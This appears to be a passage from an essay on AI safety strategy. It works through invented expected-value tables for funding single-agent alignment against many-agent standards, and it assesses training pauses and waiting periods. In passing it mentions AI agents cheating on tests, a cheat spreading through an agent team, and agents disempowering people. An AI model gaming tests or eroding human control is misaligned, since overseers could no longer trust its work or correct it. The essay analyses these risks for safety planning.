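An invented example shows how much the forecast should affect spending. Suppose a funder can pay for either research on aligning single agents or standards for many-agent systems, such as rules on how agents check one another's work. The benefits below are the percentage points by which each option would reduce the risk of catastrophe.

| Future | Aligning single agents | Many-agent standards |
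|---|---|---|
| One agent path | 10 | 3 |
| Mixed agents | 6 | 9 |
| Lasting tools | 2 | 3 |

The funder thinks lasting tools have a 20% chance. Let p be the chance of the one-agent future, which leaves 0.8 − p for mixed agents. The expected benefits are:

Single agents: 10p + 6(0.8 − p) + 2 × 0.2 = 5.2 + 4p

Standards: 3p + 9(0.8 − p) + 3 × 0.2 = 7.8 − 6p

The two scores are equal when p, the chance of the one-agent future, is 26%. Above that, aligning single agents is the better choice, even if the one-agent future is less likely than the mixed one. When p is 30%, the mixed future has a 50% chance, but aligning single agents still scores higher, at 6.4 to 6.0, because it does fairly well in both futures.

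The benefits matter as much as the odds. If developers could reliably train agents to ignore a teammate's cheat, the 6 in the table might rise to 8, lowering the threshold to 12.5%. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that well-behaved agents can still disempower people, the 6 might fall to 3, raising the threshold to about 38%. A funder may therefore learn more from experiments like Vaid's than from a better estimate of p.

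The calculation so far puts the whole budget into one option, but the first researcher on a problem usually finds more than the hundredth. Suppose instead that each option's benefit grows with the square root of spending, so four times the money achieves twice as much, and that the two benefits add up. The best ratio of spending on single agents to spending on standards is then the square of the ratio of their expected benefits at equal spending.

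| Chance of the one-agent future | Single agents | Standards | Best share for single agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 | 7.2 | 38% |
| 26% | 6.2 | 6.2 | 50% |
| 40% | 6.8 | 5.4 | 61% |
| 70% | 8.0 | 3.6 | 83% |

The threshold now matters much less, because crossing it changes the split only slightly. If one funder gives the one-agent future a 10% chance and another gives it 40%, they disagree about which option is better, but both would spend at least a third of their money on each option.

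Existing funding can matter more than the forecast. Suppose the one-agent future has a 40% chance and 90% of safety spending already goes to single agents. The next pound then does about 2.4 times as much good if spent on standards than on single agents, even though single agents deserve the larger share overall. Tomašev and colleagues think safety researchers have neglected many-agent systems, which suggests a similar conclusion for real spending, though the true ratio is unknown.

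The example also assumes that safety work doesn't change which future arrives. Suppose the risk of catastrophe without safety work is 30% in the one-agent future, 20% with mixed agents and 8% with lasting tools. If these futures have chances of 40%, 40% and 20%, the overall risk is 21.6%, and spending everything on standards reduces it to 16.2%. But good standards would make it easier for companies to connect their agents. If that moved ten points of probability from lasting tools to mixed agents, the risk would fall only to 16.8%.

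In that case the standards would appear to do more good than before, removing 6 points of risk instead of 5.4, because they had helped create the future in which people need them. A funder who measured only this reduction would miss the harm of helping to create that future.

An action can also reduce risk without making any system safer. In the same example, a law that moved ten percentage points of probability from the one-agent future to lasting tools would reduce the overall risk by 2.2 points. Work on the law would compete with research for money and attention. The law would also make some of that research less valuable, because aligning single agents has little effect in a world of tools.

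### What does a pause buy?

A pause is meant to change the order of arrival directly, by holding back capabilities while safety work continues. In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. In November, Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but rejected a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

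The main speed limit in the second essay is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a much more capable new model to improve its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by six weeks.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate what these steps would achieve. In the model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this slightly underestimates the effect. Research continues during the six weeks, so the company starts training with better methods and makes up most of the lost time.

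Waiting periods have a larger effect if companies apply them to every new AI model. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same group's forecasting model for superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Waiting period for every new model | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher (Lifland) | Delay to AI that automates nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
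|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days, or 60–90 days for Lifland | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

The delays add up over several generations of AI models, but researchers lose less than the full waiting period each time because they can still use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These figures come from a single family of models, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right.

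How much a four-month delay helps depends on how long the safety work takes. Suppose dangerous AI is due in 18 months and adequate safeguards in 24. A delay of 126 days would close about two-thirds of the six-month gap, and 37 days would close a fifth. Amodei hoped that slowing down might provide an extra year or two, but Gould and Bostock point out that these waiting periods would provide far less. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

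A waiting period has an advantage over a general slowdown because the new model can still do safety research in the meantime. Anthropic's rule bars it only from capabilities research. This is differential technology development inside a single company, and it has the same weakness. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better researcher, so the company would have to decide whether work on that method counts as safety or capabilities research.

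Short delays for safety testing also work better for some dangers than others. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests starting with 10 days and possibly increasing to 90, because problems with swarms, memory and long projects take longer to show up in tests. Even a long delay for new models wouldn't address the dangers from models already in use. Vaid's agents were existing models, and a company that couldn't train a better model might run more copies of its old one. A pause on training therefore helps most in the one-agent future and could make many-agent problems more urgent.

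Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate that agreement, but if China insisted on racing, would have companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies used *Pacing the Frontier* to ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but they did not ask for the slowdown itself.

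An economic objection is that AI progress might not restart after a pause. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that investment drives most current progress and that frightened investors would leave, causing an AI winter. That seems possible after a long pause, but much less likely after a 60-day wait that companies had planned for. Even in a winter, people would keep using existing models, so lasting tools and large groups of cheap agents would both become more likely.

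Waiting can also mean learning less. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a technology that people learn about both by developing it and by waiting. Development can't be undone, so restraint is valuable because it keeps open the option of stopping later. The paper also says that the 2023 calls for a pause now look premature, since more powerful models had done no significant harm and had taught researchers a great deal. It dates from June 2026, before METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Learning from experience works well while failures are small, but supporters of a pause fear a failure that nobody could recover from.

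*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) considers what happens if countries delay AI while other dangerous technologies, such as synthetic biology, keep advancing. A one-year delay might still reduce the total risk, because AI is probably the largest single danger, but a delay of centuries probably wouldn't.

### Which priorities survive a wrong forecast?

Some safety work is useful in all three futures, though it may not be the best choice in any of them. Checking AI's work properly is the clearest example. Vaid recommends that a system accept code only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. Hidden tests would catch a lone agent that cheats, keep a cheat from being accepted and spreading through a team, and warn a person who was about to rely on a tool's bad answer.

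Fixing flaws in widely used software protects people against a rogue AI agent, a swarm of agents or a criminal with a good AI tool. Funders should start with flaws that AI can already find. Attackers will soon find those anyway, so repairing them adds little to anyone's ability to attack.

Independent evaluation also remains useful when paths interact, because everyone can use it to see which future is arriving. Amodei and Lifland disagree about a pause, but both support risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators who work inside AI companies with roughly an employee's access. Those evaluators should test groups of agents, including groups that mix models from different companies. The measurements of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues propose need fewer resources, and would be useful in any future where change is slow enough for someone to act on them.

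How to divide safety work between single agents and standards for many agents depends on the forecast, though less than it first appears to. The case for a pause on training is strongest if one company's next few models are the main danger. A law that allowed only AI tools would make sense if it could last, but would otherwise mainly delay agents. The case for funding brain emulation for the sake of AI safety depends on the most specific forecast, because it requires a very long pause that also covers neuromorphic AI.

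Safety priorities depend more on timing than on the choice of path. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI companies and governments will make the decisions that matter within two years. A five-year research programme on economies full of AI agents would then have only a 50% chance of being useful, so it would have to achieve at least twice as much per pound as a project with immediate results. Nielsen describes the even longer task of changing markets and institutions so that they reward protective technology. There is little reason to start on it now if one accepts Jurkovic's dates, but people who expect a slower transition have good reason to, because companies will otherwise keep developing whatever sells best.
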